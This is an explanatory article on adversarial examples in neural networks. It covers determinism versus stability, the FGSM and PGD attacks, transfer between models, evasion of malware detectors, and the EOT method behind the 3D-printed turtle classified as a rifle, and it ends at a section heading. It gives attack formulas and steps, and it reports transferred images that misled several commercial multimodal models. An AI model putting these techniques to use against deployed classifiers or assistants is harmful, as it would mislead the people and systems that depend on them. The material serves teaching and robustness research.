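# Deterministic neural networks and adversarial examples: how tiny input changes flip outputs

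## What deterministic, stable, predictable and reliable mean for a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program answers most of a set of examples correctly. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network is deterministic, meaning that the same input, processed by the same computation, always gives the same output. Yet a change to the input too small for a person to notice can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the network give a wrong answer, although a person would still give the original answer.

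A deterministic network can still have adversarial examples. It gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but an adversarial example is a slightly different input, so the output can change. Much of the confusion arises because people often say "deterministic" when they mean stable, predictable or reliable. A network can be deterministic without being any of these.

### A trained network as a fixed function

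A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A digital picture is already a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs for testing classifiers, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Text has to be converted to numbers, so software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one.

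The numbers then pass through a series of layers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes a simple layer as a = Wz + b, followed by φ(a). Here z is the incoming list of numbers, W a table of weights, b a list of constants, and φ a rule that acts on each entry separately. A common φ, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result goes into the next layer, and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the answer. Language models have more elaborate layers, but they also turn a list of numbers into scores, one for each possible next token, and no step in either computation involves chance.

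### Where chance comes in

Training software usually starts from random weights. As Raschka explains in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, different starting weights lead to different final ones, so every training run produces a different model. Two networks trained on identical data can therefore make different predictions, which *VoxLogicA2* (2026), a paper about a medical-imaging tool, describes as an unsolved problem. Once trained, though, each network is a fixed function.

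Randomness can also enter after the network has computed its scores. A language model's scores are converted into probabilities, from which the surrounding software usually samples the next token. If the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead, this source of variation disappears. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise distinguishes a network with fixed weights, which is in theory deterministic, from the settings that control how random the output is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates this deliberate randomness from a less obvious kind that comes from floating-point arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum, and parallel hardware does not always add in the same order.

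Hardware can add numbers in the same order every time. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that, on the neural-network processor in Apple's M1 chip, a matrix multiplication and a two-layer network component each returned identical bits over 200 repeats of the same input. Recompiling the program or starting a new process made no difference, and a row of numbers gave the same result alone as in a batch. The results were identical because the compiled program fixes the order of the additions.

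So neural networks are not inherently non-deterministic, although some papers claim they are. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Cummings contrasts neural networks with rule-based systems and writes that on every run, "even with the same input, the outputs will be different". The Apple measurements are a direct counterexample. Her case against generative AI in weapon control rests mostly on fabricated answers, which a perfectly repeatable model can also produce. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the milder claim that a trained network fails the assumption of determinism in aviation software standards, citing the random drawing of words. But that drawing is a choice about how to use a language model's scores, and a picture classifier has no such step.

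### Two scores a tenth of a point apart

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a picture a score of 4.1 for turtle and 4.0 for rifle, so its answer is turtle. (The labels come from a real case in which a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle.) The score margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, is 0.1. If a change to the picture lowers the turtle score by 0.1 and raises the rifle score by 0.1, the scores swap and the answer becomes rifle. Halfway through that shift, both scores are 4.05 and the picture lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's top answer switches from one class to another.

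The scores change only if the picture changes. If x is the picture and δ is the change, or perturbation, the new picture is x + δ. To keep the arithmetic short, we can assume that the picture has only four brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and that both scores are linear functions of them. The gradient of a score lists how fast it changes as each input value changes. If the turtle score has the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1) and the rifle score has (−1, 1, −1, 1), then the perturbation δ = (−0.025, 0.025, −0.025, 0.025) lowers the turtle score by 4 × 0.025 = 0.1 and raises the rifle score by the same amount. In an ordinary image file, which has 256 brightness levels, 0.025 is about six levels.

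There are two common ways to measure the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, here 0.025. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, here √(4 × 0.025²) = 0.05. The two can differ greatly. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.025, the L∞ norm is still 0.025 but the L2 norm is about 1.39. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it refers to.

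The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Adding 0.025 to all four values leaves the scores at 4.1 and 4.0 because the effects cancel, although this change is exactly as large as δ by either norm. Reversing every sign in δ moves the scores to 4.2 and 3.9, which makes the answer turtle harder to flip. An attacker who knows the gradient can tell from its signs which values to raise and which to lower.

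A confident answer can be as easy to flip as a doubtful one, because the distance to the boundary depends on the steepness of the scores as well as on the margin. According to Murray, if the margin can change by at most L per unit of L2 distance, then no perturbation of length ε can change the answer as long as the margin exceeds L × ε. In the example, the margin is 0.1 and its gradient is (2, −2, 2, −2), which has length 4, so L = 4 and the boundary is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 away. If the scores were forty times as steep and the margin forty times as wide, the boundary would still be 0.025 away, even though a margin of 4 between two classes means about 98 percent confidence in turtle under the usual conversion into probabilities.

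Real networks are nonlinear, so a gradient describes the scores well only near the input where it was computed. Text is discrete, so a word cannot change by 0.025. Perturbing a prompt means replacing, adding or removing characters or words, and a "small" perturbation has to mean something like one that preserves the meaning for a reader.

### Four properties, and why determinism implies none of the others

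The European aviation regulator, EASA, defines determinism, stability, predictability and reliability separately in the glossary of its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02). It defines determinism as producing identical outputs from identical inputs. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment.

A system is stable if nearby inputs give the same output. EASA's formula requires that when two inputs differ by less than one tolerance, the outputs differ by less than another. For a classifier, the top answer is what matters, so Murray's definition fits better: an input is robust at distance ε if every input within ε of it gets the same top class. The two definitions can give different results. In the turtle example, the answer flipped even though the pair of scores moved a straight-line distance of only 0.14, which an output tolerance of 0.15 would allow. Stability in Murray's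 sense also applies only to a particular input and a particular distance. A network that gives more than one answer can't be stable everywhere, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between answers.

A network is predictable if a person can foresee its output on an untested input without running it. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI, describes this in everyday terms as "AI should do what we expect it to do". Knowing the whole program does not guarantee predictability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that mathematics and code specify a network completely, which a physicist cannot say of a physical object. The network is still hard to understand because it has millions or even trillions of parameters inside deeply nested functions.

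Reliability is the probability that a system operates correctly under a stated operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs where the system is used. This probability is meaningful even for a deterministic network, as Pai (2025) explains for a detector of runway signs in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A frozen model is either always right or always wrong on a given image, and the probability comes from which images the camera delivers. The same detector, with the same weights, may therefore be less reliable at a foggier airport.

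A deterministic program can be unreliable. For example, a program that answers "rifle" to every input is deterministic and as stable and predictable as a program can be, but it is always wrong if its users photograph only turtles. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that a failure can be predictable.

A cryptographic hash function is an extreme case of a deterministic function that is neither stable nor predictable. It turns a message of any length into a short string of bits that serves as the message's fingerprint. It has to be deterministic so that people can check a downloaded file against a published fingerprint. It is unstable at essentially every input, because its designers want a change of one bit in the message to change about half of the output bits. For example, the hash function HAVAL turns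 "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 256 bits, and changing "dog" to "cog" changes 120 of them. It is unpredictable because, although the algorithm is public, the only practical way to learn the fingerprint of a new message is to compute it. The function is still reliable, because it is meant to scramble its input.

Most small changes to most pictures leave a trained network's answer unchanged, but a search can often find one that changes it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, with a median accuracy of 95.8 percent on test images. A gradient-guided search found a small answer-changing perturbation for about 90 percent of the test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images, up to twice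 as long in the L2 norm as the smallest successful one from the search. Only 0.17 percent of the vulnerable images had their answer changed by any of the 2,000.

An attacker can steer a neural network more easily than a hash function. Each small change to a hash function's input scrambles the output, so nobody can approach a chosen output in small steps. A network's scores mostly change gradually, so an attacker can follow the gradient towards the decision boundary. This smoothness keeps the network stable in most directions, but it also makes it easy to find the directions in which a small change flips the output.

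Even so, people often assume that a deterministic system is predictable. *Deterministic AI*, a glossary entry from the consultancy Digital Leadership, promises "the same, predictable outputs every time". The entry is about systems with fixed rules, and when the list of rules is short, the two properties do tend to go together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) comes closer to making the mistake about neural networks. It rightly warns that small perturbations may cause chaotic changes in a network's output, but then contrasts such models with "deterministic software", as if networks were not deterministic. It also cites the impossibility of testing every condition as a difference. There are roughly 10 to the power of 7,398 possible CIFAR-10 images, since each has 3,072 values with 256 levels, but plenty of ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test.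 *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) correctly says that unpredictability is also intrinsic to frozen systems, which no longer learn while in operation.

An engineer who tests a deterministic, frozen network on one input knows its answer to that exact input for as long as the computation stays the same, and can reproduce any error to study it. Attackers benefit too, because a perturbed picture that causes a wrong answer once will cause it every time, provided exactly the same numbers reach the network.

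## The first adversarial examples and the arithmetic behind them

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2013 paper on image classifiers by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical copy of the image that the network got wrong. Most people in the field had assumed that a network which labels a photograph correctly would give the same label to any copy that looks identical to a person. A paper published a year later used simple arithmetic to explain how these errors could happen. Many tiny changes that all push a score the same way add up to a large change.

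### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search as an optimization problem. Take an image x, with every value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and pick a wrong label l. Then find the perturbation δ that

minimizes ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = l and every value of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

Here f is the classifier's answer and ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm of the change. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This search is a targeted attack because it looks for one chosen wrong answer.

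The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the researchers instead minimized c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, l). The loss is small when the network gives label l a high probability. Training lowers the same kind of loss by changing the weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The constant c sets how much the size of δ counts. If c is too large, δ stays too small to change the label, so the researchers searched for a value of c at which the label became l. This procedure finds a small perturbation, though not necessarily the smallest one.

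Their best-known adversarial images fooled AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The researchers picked correctly classified photographs at random and perturbed them until AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Over 64 examples, the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065. The typical change was therefore less than two of an image file's 256 brightness levels.

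They also attacked small classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Two networks with hidden layers misread only about 1.6 percent of new digits, but average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy on their own training images to zero. A linear classifier without hidden layers dropped to zero at 0.062. The linear classifier's result later became evidence about what causes adversarial examples.

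### Examples that fool other networks

An attack tailored to one set of weights might work only because of quirks in a single training run. To check, Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples made for each MNIST classifier on the others. The table gives the share of training digits that three of the classifiers misclassified, first unchanged and then with perturbations made for the classifier named on the left.

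| Perturbation made for | Average distortion | Errors of linear classifier | Errors of network with 100-unit layers | Errors of network with 200-unit layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Linear classifier with very small weights | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Network with 100-unit layers | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Network with 200-unit layers | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% |

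Some examples clearly transfer, meaning that they fool a network other than the one they were made for. The paper says that "a relatively large fraction" do, but the rates vary. Examples made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3 percent of the time, while the rate in the other direction was only 6.6 percent. The examples that fooled both deep networks on nearly half of the digits also had more than twice the distortion of the rest. The size of the distortion alone doesn't explain the transfer, since random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either deep network.

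The classifiers in the table had all learned from the same digits, so the researchers also split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. A network trained on the second half misread 2.1 percent of unchanged test digits and 5.9 percent of the examples made for an identically built network trained on the first half. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 percent. A network trained on the first half but with different layer sizes misread 26.2 percent of the examples before the enlargement and 98 percent after it. Adversarial examples therefore transfer much more easily between networks that share training data, but they can also transfer between networks that don't.

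Because of transfer, an attacker does not need to know the target's weights. They can train a similar network, compute perturbations on it, and try them on the target.

### Parallel work on malware detectors

Security researchers had independently arrived at much the same method. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 although the online copy is dated 2017. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing something from a PDF tends to break it, but adding to it is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The total increase was also limited.

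The attack changed the counts step by step in the direction that lowered the detector's score for "malicious". Whenever a step went past the limit, the algorithm moved the counts back to the edge of the allowed region. Linear detectors almost always failed after five to ten additions. Neural networks held up better at first, because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient there was too small to guide the search well. The researchers got around this by adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files.

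Biggio and colleagues also used transfer deliberately. In one scenario, the attacker didn't know the detector's weights and trained a substitute on just 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector. Attacks computed on the substitute worked almost as often as attacks with full knowledge of the detector.

They did not need the changes to be invisible, because a malicious file has to keep working after the attack but does not have to pass for the original. In their MNIST demonstration, where a classifier came to read a 3 as a 7, the changes are easy to see. Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for photographs fail even under changes that a person can hardly see.

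### The panda and the gibbon

The most reproduced adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After a change of 0.007 to the input values, about one brightness level in the image file, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. The perturbation looks like coloured static, and the network's top label for the pattern alone was "nematode", at 8.2 percent.

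Goodfellow and colleagues needed no long search to find this perturbation. They computed it in one step, from an argument about linear classifiers.

Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or w·x for short. Adding δ to the input changes the score by

w·(x + δ) − w·x = w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under a perturbation budget of ε in the L∞ norm, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε. As in the turtle example from the previous section, the signs of the weights give the best direction for each input, so the attacker chooses δ = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1. Every term then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight. If m is the mean absolute weight, the total change is

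w·δ = ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n.

The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with n. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, a typical input value moves the score by only 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007, but all of them together move it by 0.00007 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this change multiplies the odds by roughly 38,000.

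Changes of the same size but with random signs have almost no effect. If all the weights are equally large, each input adds or subtracts 0.00007 at random, and most of these contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total is ε·m·√n, or about 0.03. The chosen pattern is therefore √n, or about 388, times as effective as a typical random one. In the four-value turtle picture, it is only twice as effective. Adversarial examples seem so strange partly because people have little experience of adding up effects in 150,000 dimensions.

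The best attack depends on the budget. The PDF attacker could make only a limited number of additions, so the best plan against a linear detector was to add the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached the maximum, then move on to the next. An L∞ budget doesn't limit how many inputs can change, so the attacker changes all of them.

The argument has a gap, because whether 10.5 is a large shift depends on the image's original score. Suppose each input value is about 1 or −1, with a sign unrelated to that of its weight. The terms in the original score then mostly cancel, giving it a standard deviation of 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9, and a shift of 10.5 easily overwhelms it. But if every input's sign matched its weight's, the score would be about 1,505, and 10.5 would hardly matter. A large number of inputs therefore helps the attacker only if the weighted inputs largely cancel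 on ordinary images. The arithmetic can't establish whether they do in real networks with real photographs.

### The fast gradient sign method

Near a given image, a deep network's scores often behave roughly like weighted sums of the pixel values, with the gradient as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave this way partly by design. Engineers choose units such as ReLU, which are linear over wide ranges, because they make networks easier to train.

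They wrote J(θ, x, y) for the network's loss, where θ stands for its weights and y for the right label, and chose the perturbation

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, can also compute this one, and doing so takes about as much computation as a single training step. The attacker then moves each input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, pushes the image away from the right label without targeting a particular wrong one.

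For a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact: no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it made 1.6 percent errors on ordinary digits. With ε = 0.25 it made 99 percent. Their results on classifiers with all ten classes were similar. (Softmax regression is a linear classifier with one score per class, and a maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.)

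| Data | Classifier | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax regression | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are much larger than the one in the panda picture. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, a change that people can see but that doesn't stop them from reading the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The table is therefore evidence that a single step requiring little computation can make the networks misclassify most images with high confidence, but it provides little evidence about invisible changes.

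### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes one step of size ε. If the gradient changes along the way, the step may overshoot or go in a poor direction. An attacker can do better by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the reference attack under the name projected gradient descent. They credited the repeated-step version to earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, and the PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues already had the same basic structure. Each step computes

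xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. (The method descends on the negative of the loss, which is why the formula goes uphill.)

With an L∞ budget, projection is clipping. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The value must stay between 92 and 108. The attack begins at a random point in that range, say 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 107. A second step in the same direction would raise it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. If the sign of the gradient then reverses, the third step lowers it to 106. Every other value in the image moves at the same time by the same rule. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting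 points.

The extra steps matter most against networks that are hard to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. It classified 87.3 percent of unchanged test images correctly. The one-step attack reduced this to 56.1 percent, and 20 steps of projected gradient descent reduced it to 45.8 percent. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack, by about ten percentage points.

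Even projected gradient descent can miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues looked into this by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The final losses were all close together, which suggests that the method rarely misses a much better attack that gradients could have found. The endpoints lay far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, so an image can have a great many distinct adversarial examples within one budget. The researchers acknowledged that isolated, more damaging perturbations might still exist where a gradient search would not reach them.

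### Too nonlinear or too linear

The linear explanation contradicted what Szegedy's group first proposed. In 2013 they described adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability and compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a randomly chosen number is almost never rational. That would explain how a network can do well on a test set and still have an adversarial example next to nearly every test image. Other researchers also attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

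The 2013 paper also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The upper limits for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they allow a magnification of about 790,000. The researchers warned that a large limit doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that such a limit describes the whole input space rather than the surroundings of a particular image. The notes also record David Choi's suggestion, a month before the linear explanation appeared, that the effect might be generic in very high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so most images might lie near some decision boundary.

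Goodfellow and colleagues had good evidence against the picture of scattered pockets. Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, which extreme nonlinearity can't explain, and the 2013 paper's own figures show one failing at about the same distortion as the deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a digit further and further along the gradient-sign direction and recorded a maxout network's scores. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. So the adversarial examples filled broad regions, which an attacker can reach by going far enough in roughly the right direction.

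Broad regions also help explain transfer, because two networks with similar gradients will fail in overlapping regions. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier. To test this, they ran a softmax regression on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The figure was 54.3 percent for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear because its units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. The difference fits the proposal, but some agreement would occur anyway because certain digits look alike.

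*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" and proposed a different one. Taken literally, the linear explanation is wrong about deep networks. A ReLU network consists of many pieces, and its scores are exactly linear within each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method for finding every piece that a straight line passes through, and applied it to the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart. If the network were linear between the two images, the line would stay inside one piece, but it crossed many, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average.

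Yet the attack had worked on those same images, probably because it needs much less than full linearity. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared entire gradients, with one entry per input value, whereas the attack succeeds if the score for the right answer falls far enough along one line. The gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting the fall along that line.

Mathematicians have since proved that this weaker condition is enough in networks with random weights, as networks have before training. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) showed that if an input with d values has length √d, one gradient step of length about 1 usually flips the answer. For a picture with 150,528 values, that step is about a quarter of one percent of the picture's length. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random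 ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks by proving that the gradient is large and barely changes in a wide region around the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the earlier limits on layer width and proved only that the network is approximately linear along the gradient direction. These theorems show that adversarial examples can arise without overfitting or any training data, but not that trained networks fail for the same reason.

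### What later work kept

Experiments support the role of the number of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which varied the number of input values but kept the content the same. Across many kinds of network, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as the resolution rose. Targeted attacks also became easier, and the extra distortion they needed over untargeted ones shrank. The 2013 figures fit this loosely. The average perturbation had an L2 length of about 1.7 on MNIST and about 2.5 for AlexNet, assuming AlexNet's input had 150,528 values. These lengths are similar, but the AlexNet change was spread over many more values, so it was about a tenth as large per value.

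The cause of this trend is still unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy much smaller regions of the input space than most geometric theories assume, but they could not say whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism, and proposed that networks become vulnerable by packing more features into their layers than the layers can keep separate. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats the linear explanation as the first of several competing theories. Another attributes adversarial examples to the features networks learn from their data, a theory compatible with networks being approximately linear.

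The attack methods have lasted better than the theory. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Adversarial examples also still transfer between models, at a much larger scale than MNIST. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary projected gradient descent on publicly available image models to make pictures that misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, without access to those four models' weights.

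## The printed turtle classified as a rifle

The attacks in the previous section changed the exact numbers a network received. Outside a laboratory, an attacker can usually change only a physical object, which a camera turns into different numbers from every angle and in every light. In 2017, researchers at MIT and a group called LabSix 3D-printed a turtle with a colour pattern that led a standard image classifier to label most photographs of it "rifle". Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), in response to evidence that adversarial pictures stop working when the viewpoint changes.

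### The argument that cars need not worry

Ordinary adversarial pictures are fragile and can stop fooling a classifier when they are slightly resized or rotated. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) shows a perturbed photograph of a cat that the classifier InceptionV3 labels "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restores the label "tabby cat". In a picture 300 pixels wide, that moves the left and right edges by about a third of a pixel each. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (LabSix, 2017) includes a cat that InceptionV3 labels "guacamole" until someone turns the picture slightly.

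Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had shown in 2016 that some perturbed pictures still fooled a network after being printed and photographed. But they took the photographs almost head-on and used printed markers to straighten each one and crop it to the outline of the original.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested perturbed stop signs on YOLO, a detector. A detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it, while a classifier gives one label to the whole picture. The perturbations were large, up to 51 brightness levels out of 255, and the signs were printed on A4 paper and photographed from two distances. From half a metre, YOLO found 65 percent of the unperturbed signs but only 29 percent of those perturbed with a repeated-step gradient attack. From 1.5 metres, the perturbation made almost no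 difference, as YOLO found 28 percent of the unperturbed signs and 27 percent of the perturbed ones.

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and classified all the other frames correctly. They concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over recent frames.

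Their measurements support this conclusion less well than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the unperturbed signs too, so an attack had few detections to disrupt. The researchers also used the fast gradient sign method to compute perturbations against a separate traffic-sign classifier, then tested the perturbed signs on YOLO. This time the attack worked better from further away. YOLO found the perturbed signs 70 percent as often as unperturbed ones from half a metre, but only 23 percent as often from 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggested that the patterns made for the classifier were coarser, so the camera could pick them up more easily from a distance.

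More importantly, they had computed every perturbation for a single view, so their experiment couldn't rule out perturbations designed for many views. They raised this possibility, and wrote that if nobody could construct such perturbations, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". Athalye's post the following week included a cat picture that remained adversarial under random zooms, and another that remained adversarial under random rotations, shifts and noise as well as zooms.

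### Expectation Over Transformation

The method behind the turtle is called Expectation Over Transformation, or EOT. Instead of searching for a change that works in one picture, it searches for a change that works on average over many simulated photographs. The attacker controls the object's texture, meaning the colour pattern on its surface, and leaves the shape alone. The search goes as follows:

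1. The attacker lists what can vary between photographs, such as the object's pose, the lighting, camera noise and printing errors, and chooses a range for each.
2. A program draws random values from these ranges and renders a picture of the textured object for each draw.
3. The classifier processes every picture, and the program averages the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the target class, here "rifle".
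4. The program subtracts a penalty for visible changes in colour.
5. It computes the gradient of the result with respect to the texture, changes the texture slightly in the direction that improves the result, and returns to step 2 with new draws.

In symbols, the search looks for the texture x′ that maximizes

E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

Here x is the original texture, y is the target class, and t is a randomly drawn transformation that turns a texture into a picture. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class for that picture, and E is the average over all transformations within the attacker's ranges. LAB codes colours so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The constant λ sets the weight given to visible changes, much as c did in the 2013 search for small perturbations.

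The logarithm heavily penalizes views in which the attack fails, so improving those views raises the score more than improving views where it already works. Suppose one texture gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.001 from the side, while another gives it 0.5 from both. The average probabilities are almost the same, but the average logarithm is about −3.5 for the first texture and −0.7 for the second, so the second scores much higher.

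Computing the gradient with respect to the texture requires a formula for how each texture value affects each pixel. For a fixed pose and lighting, a simple renderer makes every pixel a weighted mixture of texture values plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b. M is a table of weights that maps parts of the texture to pixels, and b holds the background. If g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg. This means the gradient for each texture value is the sum of the gradients of the pixels it contributes to, weighted by how much it contributes. M and b change with every pose, so the program has to recompute them each time. This was slow, so Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 renderings and reused up to 32 of them in the next step.

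The table lists the ranges they used for flat pictures and for objects they intended to print. Brightness and colour values run from 0 to 1, and distances and shifts are in the renderer's units.

| What varied | Flat pictures | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Size or camera distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any |
| Position | Anywhere within the frame | Shift of −0.05 to 0.05 |
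| Background | Not varied | Solid colours, from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Amount added to brightness | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Factor multiplying brightness | Not varied | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Amount added to each colour channel | Not varied | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Factor multiplying each colour channel | Not varied | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Standard deviation of random noise | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

The colour-channel ranges allow for the 3D printer's colour errors, which varied from print to print. The rotation range for objects covers every orientation, but the longest camera distance is only 1.2 times the shortest, whereas Lu and colleagues had compared distances that differed by a factor of three. The turtle is therefore a better answer to their point about angles than to their point about distance.

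Wider ranges usually require a larger perturbation, because one pattern has to work in more situations. No pattern could work if the transformation replaced every pixel with a random value. But attackers have used EOT to defeat defences that alter a picture in milder random ways before classifying it.

### Results for pictures, simulated objects and prints

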